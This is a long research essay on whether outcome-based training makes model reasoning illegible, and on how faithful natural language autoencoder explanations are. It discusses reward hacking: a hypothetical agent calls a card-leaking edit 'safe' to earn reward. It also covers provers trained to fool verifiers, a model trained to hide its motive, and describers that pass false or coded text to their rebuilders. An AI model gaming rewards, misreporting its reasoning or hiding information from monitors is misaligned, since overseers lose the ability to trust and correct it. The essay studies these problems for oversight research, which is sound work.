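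This means we can no longer attribute most of o3's repetitions to outcome-based training. That weakens the evidence for drift, since the repetitions are what most people have in mind when they call o3's reasoning illegible. But it strengthens the evidence from the new uses of "scoreboard" and "aggregator", which appeared before the safety training and so can't be a result of it. Only a few of the earlier transcripts are public. After reading them, nostalgebraist still finds them harder to follow than the reasoning of any other company's models.

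The same finding makes legible models harder to interpret. If imitating examples of reasoning made o3's reasoning worse, we can't assume that training on another model's reasoning improved theirs.

Claude's reasoning is among the easiest to read, and it once looked like good evidence against Schoen. Anthropic had said that, starting with Claude 4.5, it no longer directly rewarded its models' reasoning, although these models first learned to imitate earlier models' reasoning. Their reasoning stayed legible, as nostalgebraist would expect if a good starting point is enough.

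It then emerged that Anthropic's training had touched the reasoning after all. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents:

| Models | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward, in about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview |
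| Opus 4.6 | An earlier error did the same in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
| Opus 4 | Training exposed the reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy of avoiding this |

An episode is one attempt at a training task. When an episode's reward can depend on the reasoning as well as the result, a model may learn to write reasoning that earns a better score. Schoen takes the incidents as a reason to stop citing Claude as a model that stayed legible without help. nostalgebraist doubts that the incidents explain much, because the grader had no instructions about what to do with the reasoning it received.

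Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt also thinks the accidents weren't the main influence on Claude's reasoning. He guesses that training on Claude's answers carries over to its reasoning, since Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between the two and sometimes does its thinking in the answer. The example reasoning that Claude learned from at the start may also have left some things out. He thinks the main effect is that Claude writes down less of its reasoning than OpenAI's models do.

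If Greenblatt is right, Claude's words could mean exactly what we take them to mean while its reasoning leaves out more of what an overseer needs than o3's does. Readability would then be a poor reason to prefer Claude's reasoning, because o3 often states plainly what it intends to do, even though it uses odd words.

The largest of the accidents might also help settle the dispute. According to a statement by Anthropic that one of Redwood Research's readers quotes, the error affected only operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It apparently didn't affect software engineering. If exposure to the reward keeps Claude's words close to their ordinary use, they should have shifted further from that use in its reasoning about software than in its reasoning about office work. A clear difference would support Schoen, but finding no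 difference wouldn't prove much, because habits can carry over from one kind of task to another.

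## Why does training change how words are used, and what does it cost to prevent it?

Schoen and nostalgebraist agree that outcome-based training can change a model's language, but they disagree about how often it does. The reward depends only on the result, but it also changes how likely the model is to write each word leading up to that result.

### How a reward for results reaches a single word

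DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training method behind R1-Zero, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt gets a score that compares its reward with the others':

score = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the whole text of a right attempt more likely and the whole text of a wrong one less likely. If an unusual use of a word appears mostly in right attempts, it becomes more common, whether or not it helped produce the right answer.

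Unusual wording sometimes helps. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, examined saved versions of a small model and found that it mixed Chinese and English more as outcome-based training went on. Among attempts at the same problem, those that mixed languages were right more often, so GRPO reinforced the mixing. A larger model, QwQ-32B-Preview, switched language in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese maths problems, compared with 8.8% for a related model without this kind of training. Some switches had an obvious use. For example, the English word "undefined" is a single token and is less ambiguous than its Chinese equivalents, one of which can also mean "meaningless".

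The coding agent's use of "safe" could change without any such benefit. Suppose the only edit that passes a task's tests also leaks card numbers. In 99 attempts out of 100, the agent writes that the edit isn't safe and holds it back, so it gets no reward. In the other attempt, it carelessly writes "the change is safe", submits the edit and gets the reward. Training makes this occasional mistake more likely, so the agent doesn't have to invent a new use for the word.

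### Measuring the distance from human language

To prove anything general about such changes, Sullivan and Koller needed a measure of drift. They chose the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts things that really follow another. To find the divergence from people to a model, we take a text that a person might write, divide its probability of coming from a person by its probability of coming from the model, and take the logarithm. We then average this over all the texts people might write, counting each as often as they would write it:

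D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

Here t is a text, P(t) is the probability that people write it, and Q(t) is the probability that the model writes it. The divergence is zero if the model writes every text as often as people do. It grows without limit as Q(t) approaches zero for any text that people write.

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as the average divergence over prompts x:

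LD(π) = average over x of D( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

As before, z is the reasoning and y the answer. Nobody knows the human probabilities P, so nobody can calculate this number for a real model, but it can still appear in a proof.

The measure counts every difference in wording, including those that wouldn't mislead anyone. Suppose people begin a conclusion with "So" half the time and "Thus" half the time, while a model writes "Thus" 99% of the time. This harmless habit adds about 1.6 to the divergence. Then suppose that two edits in every 100 are hazardous. People call those two "unsafe" 99% of the time, while the model calls them "safe" 99% of the time and matches people on all the others. This dangerous difference adds only about 0.09, roughly 18 times less than the harmless habit, because hazardous edits are rare.

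### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller assume that texts have a maximum length, and that people and models give every possible text at least a tiny probability. They then prove three things:

1. Outcome-based training permits unlimited drift.
2. For any run of supervised fine-tuning, there is a finite limit that its drift can't exceed.
3. Under outcome-based training, any cap on drift also caps the reward. A looser cap always allows a higher one.

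The proof that outcome-based training permits unlimited drift treats training as a series of versions of a model whose expected reward never falls. A model would earn the highest possible reward if it always responded to a prompt with the reasoning that people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. If we gradually blend that model into the starting model, the reward never falls, but the probability of ordinary reasoning shrinks towards zero and the drift grows without limit.

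This proves only that the reward doesn't rule out such a path. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that real training might not take it, and they cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

Supervised fine-tuning has a limit because the model must never get worse at predicting the example texts. Any text has some small chance of appearing among the examples, so the model can't assign zero probability to any text.

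But this limit can be so high that it guarantees very little. It grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability among the examples. If each token of some 100-token passage is twice as probable in human writing as among the examples, the ratio for the passage is 2¹⁰⁰, more than 10³⁰. Fine-tuning also keeps a model close to its examples, good or bad. If the engineers who wrote the examples called every edit safe once its tests passed, the model will learn to do the same.

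### Three small models and school maths

Outcome-based training permits drift but doesn't require it, so something else must determine when drift happens. Sullivan and Koller suspected that it happens when a model has to discover new behaviour, and not when it only needs to do more reliably what it can already do. They trained small, pretrained-only versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with worked solutions. In some runs the model learned to imitate the solutions, and in others it was rewarded for right answers. They used five random seeds for each combination of model and method, for a total of 30 runs.

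To measure legibility, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other small models read each part without seeing the question and guessed the answer it was leading to. A guess counted as correct if it matched the trained model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong. In the table, a negative gap means reasoning from outcome-based training was harder to follow than reasoning from imitation.

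| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Right after outcome-based training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Right after imitation | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap for other models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap for models from sibling runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but it often kept writing after its answer and made up further questions. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems, and they were the only models whose reasoning became less legible. The gaps were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with about the same accuracy. They had predicted this pattern, but with only three models and one dataset, they can't rule out that some other difference between Qwen and the rest explains it.

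For the last row, the readers were models of the same type, given the same training with different seeds. Within both Llama and Gemma, models trained for results followed one another's reasoning less well than models trained by imitation did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, a developer can't assume that a second model trained on the same data will understand the first. The result was the reverse for Qwen.

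These findings concern how easy the text is to follow and don't show that any word changed its meaning. In a problem about DVD sales, the imitation-trained Llama starts calculating in its first line. The one trained for results begins "The number of customers he has on Tuesday is 8" and restates another fact before it does any arithmetic. Every word has its usual sense, but someone who reads only the first part sees less of the calculation.

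### Drifting without limit in perfect English

According to the theorem, a cap on drift also caps reward, so Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept increasing drift if they want to keep improving frontier models with outcome-based training. That would be a serious problem for overseers, but the theorem depends on what the measure of drift includes.

The proof starts with the model that earns the most reward, which always gives the answer most likely to be right. People sometimes give other answers, so this model's divergence from people is infinite. The highest-reward model under any finite cap on divergence must therefore be a different one, and blending in a little of the first model would raise its reward. Since no model within the cap earns more reward than that one, the blend must exceed the cap.

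Nothing in this argument requires the reasoning to change. Suppose that for some question, people and the model all write exactly the same piece of English reasoning. People then give the right answer with probability 0.6. If the model does so with probability 0.99, its divergence is

0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.01) ≈ 1.2

The table shows what happens as the model improves. It also gives the divergence in the other direction, from the model to people, which averages over what the model writes:

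| Model's chance of a right answer | From people to the model | From the model to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.9999 | 3.0 | 0.51 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.51 |

By Sullivan and Koller's measure, a model that always answers correctly diverges infinitely from people, even if the wording of its reasoning hasn't changed. Measured in the other direction, the divergence rises only to 0.51, because people often write the right answer. A cap of 0.51 on the divergence in that direction would therefore allow a perfect score.

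Sullivan and Koller anticipate the argument that only the answers need to change. They consider a task so hard that people usually reason wrongly and get wrong answers. If a model's answers became right while its reasoning stayed like ours, it would be writing wrong reasoning followed by right answers. They think this implies the model no longer interprets the reasoning as we do.

In one of their examples, Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily. A Gemma model trained for results wrote "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100 friends", which is false, then added 20 to get 120, the right total for both. "Lily's total" seems to stand for the number the two would have if Amy had made only as many friends as Lily. But the model got just 12% of problems right, so this could easily be a mistake that happened to give the right answer.

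A model may also reach a right answer after wrong reasoning because it works out the answer without using what it wrote. In that case the reasoning is unfaithful, and its words may mean what they always did. More importantly, a model can write correct reasoning more often than people do, as a good mathematician does. An overseer would welcome this, but it is a large drift by Sullivan and Koller's measure, because the model almost never writes the mistakes that people usually make.

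So the theorem shows that a model can't do better than people at a task while writing exactly what they would write, mistakes included, but not that better performance requires words to change their meanings. It also doesn't show how much reward a model would lose under a given cap, and Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested it in an experiment.

Comparisons between existing models suggest a weak negative relationship between performance and legibility. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave parts of 12 open models' reasoning to weaker models and checked whether it helped them solve the problem. Reasoning from the more accurate models tended to help less, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked second to last for how much its reasoning helped. But reasoning from Kimi K2 Thinking,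 also among the three most accurate models, helped the most.

### A reward for keeping to one language

Developers have several ways to keep a model's language from changing during training, and some have measured the effect on performance. To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the intended language. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this made performance slightly worse. Maths results stayed about the same, but coding results fell.

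Other studies also find that controlling which language a model writes in can make it less accurate, though not on every test. When Li and colleagues prevented QwQ-32B-Preview from writing any English in response to Chinese questions, its accuracy on one maths test fell by 5.6 percentage points, but its results improved on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing a language-consistency reward made a small model more accurate, but the model then answered every question in English, whatever language the question was in.

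DeepSeek's reward protects only the choice of language, not what the words mean. The problem it addressed may also have been small. Li and colleagues found that R1-Zero, trained without the reward, switched languages less often than R1, contrary to DeepSeek's account. They suggest this may be because they always had the models write the most probable next token.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

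Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from an earlier version of itself. In the standard form given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is a number β times the KL divergence from the model to the earlier version, so it is high when the model writes text the earlier version would rarely have written.

This can protect meaning as well as style, because the earlier version also reads the prompt. If it would hardly ever have called a certain edit safe, the agent pays for doing so, even though the sentence is perfectly good English. How much protection this gives depends on β. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image models, gives a formula that applies equally to text. It assumes that a success earns 1 and a failure 0, and that training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty. If the starting model succeeds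 with probability q, the trained model succeeds with probability p, where

p / (1 − p) = e^(1/β) · q / (1 − q)

We can apply this to the task where the only edit that passes the tests leaks card numbers. The agent starts by calling that edit safe and submitting it once in 100 attempts, so q is 0.01:

| Strength of the penalty, β | How often the trained agent calls the leaking edit safe and submits it |
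|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.001 | practically always |

A strong penalty keeps the word close to its old use, but it also limits anything else the starting model rarely did, good or bad. If the rare success were a clever and harmless solution, a β of 1 would hold that to 2.7% as well.

DeepSeek used a β of 0.001 for R1-Zero, which by this formula puts no practical limit on the reward. It also replaced the earlier version with the latest one every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. Such a penalty limits how quickly a model's language changes more than how much it can change. Some developers use no penalty at all. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) notes that the inventors of DAPO, the training method that Sullivan and Koller used, recommend dropping the penalty for better performance, but in that study's own experiments, training easily collapsed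 without one.

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, measured the cost of several remedies in the game of translating from French through English to German. As before, a higher German score means more success at the task, and a higher English score means less drift:

| Training | German score | English score |
|---|---|---|
| English-writing network frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
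| Task reward only | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With continued imitation of human translations | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |
| With seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |

The KL penalty didn't lower the German score, but it did little to preserve the English, perhaps because, like Lee and colleagues' reward for fluency, it relied on a language model that was not given the French. Continued imitation preserved most of the English but lowered the German score by one point.

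Elastic Reset, the researchers' own method, keeps a running average of the network's internal numbers. Every 23,000 steps, it resets the network to that average and the average to the starting network. It kept the English as good as the frozen network's and lost only 0.3 points on the German score. Seeded iterated learning, which had done well in its inventors' experiments, did worse than the task reward alone on both scores, even after Noukhovitch and colleagues tuned it extensively and consulted the inventors.

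### Imitating readable reasoning

Before R1's outcome-based training, DeepSeek had it imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. To make them, DeepSeek collected reasoning from R1-Zero and kept what was readable and led to right answers. Annotators rewrote some of it in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The scores at successive stages of R1's training look like this:

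| Test | R1-Zero | After imitation | After outcome-based training with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (maths) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The final scores are a better measure of how much readability hurts performance than the drop after imitation, because at that stage R1 hadn't yet had any outcome-based training. R1 ended up slightly ahead of R1-Zero on one maths test and well ahead in coding, but behind on the other maths test and in science. R1's training differed in so many other ways that we can't say how much of this is due to the readable examples.

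Many of the annotators' changes were stylistic. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often wrote "I". DeepSeek warns that such writing may lead to unwarranted trust, and that the human-sounding reasoning mostly reflects DeepSeek's own choices.

Imitation can also protect meaning, because each example pairs a problem with its reasoning and so shows *when* to use a word. But if R1-Zero had used a word in an odd sense, an annotator who didn't notice might have written a fluent sentence using the word's ordinary meaning. The example would then be easy to read but wrong about how R1-Zero reached its answer.

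Training a model by imitation before training it for results can also keep it using its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small Qwen model for results on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured how much its answer depended on the reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the answer became less likely. They also measured whether another model could reach a definite answer from the reasoning alone. Dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and clarity to the other model fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up very low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well.

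When the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, a reward for right answers doesn't favor any particular use of words. A little imitation training beforehand raised both measures. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result. One model stopped writing reasoning partway through outcome-based training, while models that had first imitated examples of reasoning stayed coherent.

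Yu and colleagues also tried rewarding the two qualities directly, along with right answers. On these puzzles, both improved, and the model was as accurate as when it was rewarded only for right answers. Rewarding clarity also does more to preserve meaning than counting English words, because the other model has to understand the text to use it. But the reward covers only what that model needs to find the answer, so a false remark about why the trained model chose its method could go unnoticed.

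### Training against a reader that can be fooled

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier tried to make a model's solutions easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), they first trained a model on school maths, rewarding only right answers. The model became much more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct became slower and less accurate.

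The researchers then trained the model, the *prover*, together with a much smaller *verifier*. Each round had two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for *wrong* solutions that do.

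The sneaky solutions that fool one verifier are used to train the next, so each verifier is harder to fool than the last. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they had judged the untrained model's, and the helpful prover was far more accurate than that model. But it was less accurate than the prover trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other prover's at 80%.

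This method protects some meaning as well as style. In one sneaky solution from late in training, the error was hidden in the step that turned the problem's words into an equation, and a verifier can catch such an error only by keeping track of what the words mean. A prover and verifier could in principle develop a private code, like the partners in the signalling game. But the people who judged the solutions had no part in the training, and they also found the helpful ones easier to judge. The method requires problems with known answers, so to protect the word "safe", the company would need many edits that someone had already found to be harmless or hazardous.

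Kim and Lee avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. They train a *solver* only to get right answers, and a *translator* then turns its solution into one that a verifier can check. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained in a game like Kirchner and colleagues'. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow.

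The translation also doesn't have to describe how the solver got its answer. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it ends with the same answer, and 99.8% did. Suppose the coding agent were the solver and submitted an edit because the tests passed. A translator could explain in clear English that the edit was safe because no customer data left the system, and this would count as faithful because it also ends with submitting the edit.

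## Can readable English carry information and still say false things?

Kim and Lee's translator can misdescribe how the solver reached its answer and still count as faithful. A stricter method would require the text to contain enough information to rebuild the internal state it describes. In May 2026, Anthropic published such a method, the *natural language autoencoder*. It is designed to produce English, and training rewards it for being informative, but much of the text it produces is false.

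### From numbers to words and back

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, at every token. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code, usually a shorter one, and then rebuilds the input from the code. In Anthropic's method, the input is an activation and the code is a few short paragraphs of English.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of the same model and proceed as follows:

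1. The first copy, the *target*, reads a text. The researchers record its activation h at one token, in a layer at or beyond the middle of the network.
2. The second copy, which we can call the *describer*, receives h in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. Its prompt asks it to explain what h represents, and it writes a description z.
3. The third copy, the *rebuilder*, reads only z and produces a guess ĥ at the original activation.
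4. Training adjusts the rebuilder to bring ĥ closer to h. It also rewards the describer according to how close ĥ came:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

To measure success over many activations, they calculate the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A rebuilder that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing h̄ gives an error of 50 and the rebuilder's error is 15, the rebuilder scores 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

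The reward doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. The describer and the rebuilder are in the same position as the partners in the signalling game, who got a perfect score with a swapped code. Suppose an activation in the coding agent represents that the tests have passed, and the describer always writes "the agent has found a hazard" for it. The pair still gets a perfect score if the rebuilder has learned to turn those words into that activation.

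The English comes from the way training starts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read many texts and say what a language model reading each one must be "thinking about", but Claude mostly described the text. The describer learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the rebuilder learned to reconstruct activations from the descriptions. During the reward stage, a KL penalty kept the describer's writing close to what it had learned. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably produce unreadable codes even with the supervised start, though they haven't seen this happen.

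### A rhyme, an audit and a secret word

The descriptions do contain information about the target. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, Opus had not yet written any of the second line, but the describer wrote about rabbits when given the activation from that point. This suggested that Opus had planned the rhyme.

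To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both descriptions through the rebuilder and added the difference between the two resulting activations to Opus's own activation at the line break. When they added enough of it, Opus stopped writing "rabbit" and produced lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

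The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might have made Opus more likely to write that word, whatever it had planned. A second experiment partly answers this objection. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number but included a reward formula in its instructions that favoured even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the description to replace rewards with penalties. Adding the resulting difference to Opus's internal state made it give odd numbers more often, though the edit hadn't mentioned odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the altered state affects the choice but doubt that this makes it a belief about rewards. It might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer.

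The method has also helped with audits. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the other language well before Opus switched to it. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the responses in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

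Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarises a more systematic test. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do things the model believed automatic graders liked, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this motive. An AI auditor that couldn't search the training data discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for examining the model's internal states. However, the describer was a copy of the altered Haiku, so it may have known about the motive from its own training instead of finding it in the activations.

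Other researchers have ruled out that explanation in a simpler case by using a describer trained for the original model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the target was one of twelve models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The describer had not been trained on any of the altered models, yet its descriptions named the right word at 14% to 27% of the positions tested. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave a describer the difference between an altered model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most of their models.

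### How much of it is false?

The description that revealed the planned rabbit also included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" as if it came from the prompt, but the prompt contained nothing like it. Such invented details are called *confabulations*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Opus's describer was more often right about the theme of a text than about its details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens, and confirming any finding by another method.

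Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and truth separately for four describers that Anthropic had released for open models. To measure usefulness, they showed another language model only the description and asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. To measure truth, they had a language model split each description into separate claims and check them against the text:

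| Target model | Right continuation picked | Claims the text contradicted or didn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

One of their examples shows that a description can be both informative and false. The source text read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The Qwen description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader learns that the text reveals someone's real name and that the surname probably has a double "l", but every name is wrong.

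The figures may exaggerate both results, because a reader who knows only the topic can often recognise the right continuation, and a claim with no support in the text can still be true of the model. For example, a describer may report a rhyme that the model has planned but not yet written. The wrong names can't be explained this way, though, and an overseer who took every sentence in its ordinary sense would form many false beliefs about what the model had read.

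It's less clear whether training makes the descriptions less truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat for their Claude models. They were somewhat surprised, because deleting a true claim from a description hurt the rebuilding more than deleting a false one, so training should have favored true claims. When Lek and colleagues trained new describers for three smaller models, confabulation and bad writing both increased as the score improved. They reduced the increase by making the reward depend on which activations a description rules out, as well as on a single best guess. With this method, 60.8% of the claims for Gemma-3-12B still lacked support, compared with 77.8% with standard training.

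### Starting from false descriptions

In a July 2026 study that Lek and colleagues cite, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested what happens when the describer learns its English from bad guesses by Claude. They trained two natural language autoencoders for the small model Qwen2.5-7B. One began with Claude's normal descriptions. For the other, they told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write related nonsense that was entirely false. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century.

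Both autoencoders then had the same reward training. Zhang and Turner took 1,000 texts that neither had seen and had Claude Opus 4.8 score each claim in the descriptions. They call a claim *plausible* if it is true of the text, because nobody knows the whole truth about what the activation represents:

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reward training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
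| Variance explained after reward training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before reward training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reward training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The describer with the false start nearly caught up with the normal describer's score without becoming at all truthful. Training made the normal describer much less truthful, even as its score rose.

One test text recommended doing a set on an exercise machine and then another exercise against a partner's resistance. It broke off in the middle of the word "exercise", and both describers correctly reported that it ended in "exer". The normal describer called the text marketing for exercise and rehabilitation, while the other described a book about designing exercise books.

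Reward training does remove some kinds of nonsense. In another run, Zhang and Turner added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's descriptions. The describer learned to copy it, then dropped it completely within about the first 100 steps of reward training. Because the sentence was always the same, it gave the rebuilder no information and took up limited space. But a false sentence that varies with the text can help the rebuilder, and in that case the reward does not discourage it.

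### Why do false descriptions score so well?

Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations. The first is that a few true words carry most of the information. Although instructed to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, usually in the last paragraph of its description. An earlier blog post, *some observations about nla explanations*, examined that paragraph's importance for Gemma-3-12B, using 40,000 tokens. Removing the last of the three paragraphs greatly increased the rebuilding error, while removing the first two barely changed it.

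Zhang and Turner then trained an autoencoder on the last paragraphs alone. It reached 0.67 after 540 steps, close to the 0.70 that the normal one reached after about 780. The token a model has just read has a large effect on its activation, so naming that token helps a lot in rebuilding the activation. But an overseer learns nothing new from it, because she can already see the token.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, also found that the score depends little on the specific claims in a description. Dingeto changed 1,517 claims, one at a time, to false alternatives in descriptions from Anthropic's released describer for Qwen2.5-7B. The rebuilding got noticeably worse for only about 2% of these changes. The true share may be higher, because the test isn't very sensitive.

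Zhang and Turner's second explanation is that the false claims themselves carry information. If Claude tended to write about Portugal when a text was about Latin America, the rebuilder could learn to treat "Portugal" as a sign of Latin America. The word would then work as "punk" did in the translation game, where it stood for "child".

Dingeto found codes of this kind in very small networks trained on invented stories and market scenes, where every fact about each text was known. In all five runs with standard training, the describer used false wording that the rebuilder relied on. When Dingeto replaced the rebuilder with one trained separately, the share of claims that mattered to the rebuilding fell from 53–89% to 8–23% in the parts of the descriptions that contained a code. True claims remained useful to the new rebuilder, so it wasn't just worse at reading.

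Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the describer's choice of synonyms and order of points carried little hidden information. But translating a false claim about Portugal into French doesn't change the claim, so these tests would miss a code made of false claims.

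The first explanation probably accounts for most of the score in Zhang and Turner's experiment, since the last paragraph alone did nearly as well as the full description. Their results don't show how much the second explanation contributes.

Their percentages also may not apply to larger models. They used one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup. They note that Anthropic's describer for Opus 4.6 did much better: 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, as were 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. Yet this more truthful describer scored 0.61, lower than either of theirs, although comparing scores across different models is risky.

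Šekrst and Geld explain why the score is a poor guide to truth. To rebuild an activation, a description only has to pick it out from the others, and a false description can do that, as "the man with a martini" did in Grandy's example. For instance, a description might say that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the state, the score will be the same whether or not the second part is true.

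### Are the two describers rival translation manuals?

Zhang and Turner's two describers translate the same model's activations into English. They learned from the same reward and reach almost the same score, but they make conflicting claims about the same activation. They look like a step toward a pair of rival translation manuals, which Quine never produced for a real language.

The describers can also succeed through adjustments that cancel out, like the manuals for "gavagai". Each describer has its own rebuilder, and an oddity in one can offset an oddity in the other. If the score were our only evidence, we would have almost no reason to believe one describer over the other.

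But we have other evidence, including the text that the target model read. Anyone can check that it was about physical exercise, not a book. Judged against that text, one describer was right about ten times as often as the other, and both were usually wrong. Quine's translation manuals would pass every such check, because they fit all possible evidence about the speaker's use of the language. The describers fit only one measurement, and each leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained. Their scores differ by 0.02.

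Quine also concluded that there is no fact about which manual is correct. The experiment establishes a much smaller claim, that one kind of evidence is too weak to settle what an activation represents. The two scores give no reason to doubt that there is a fact about whether a text concerns exercise or a book.

We could try to preserve the parallel by reading the second describer's text as a code instead of as English, but then the overseer would need a manual, and she wanted English so that she wouldn't need one. If "Portugal" reliably stands for Latin America, a manual that translates it that way would make the sentence true. We could learn such a swapped code by comparing many descriptions with their texts. But if most of the false claims contribute nothing to the rebuilding, there may be no code to learn.

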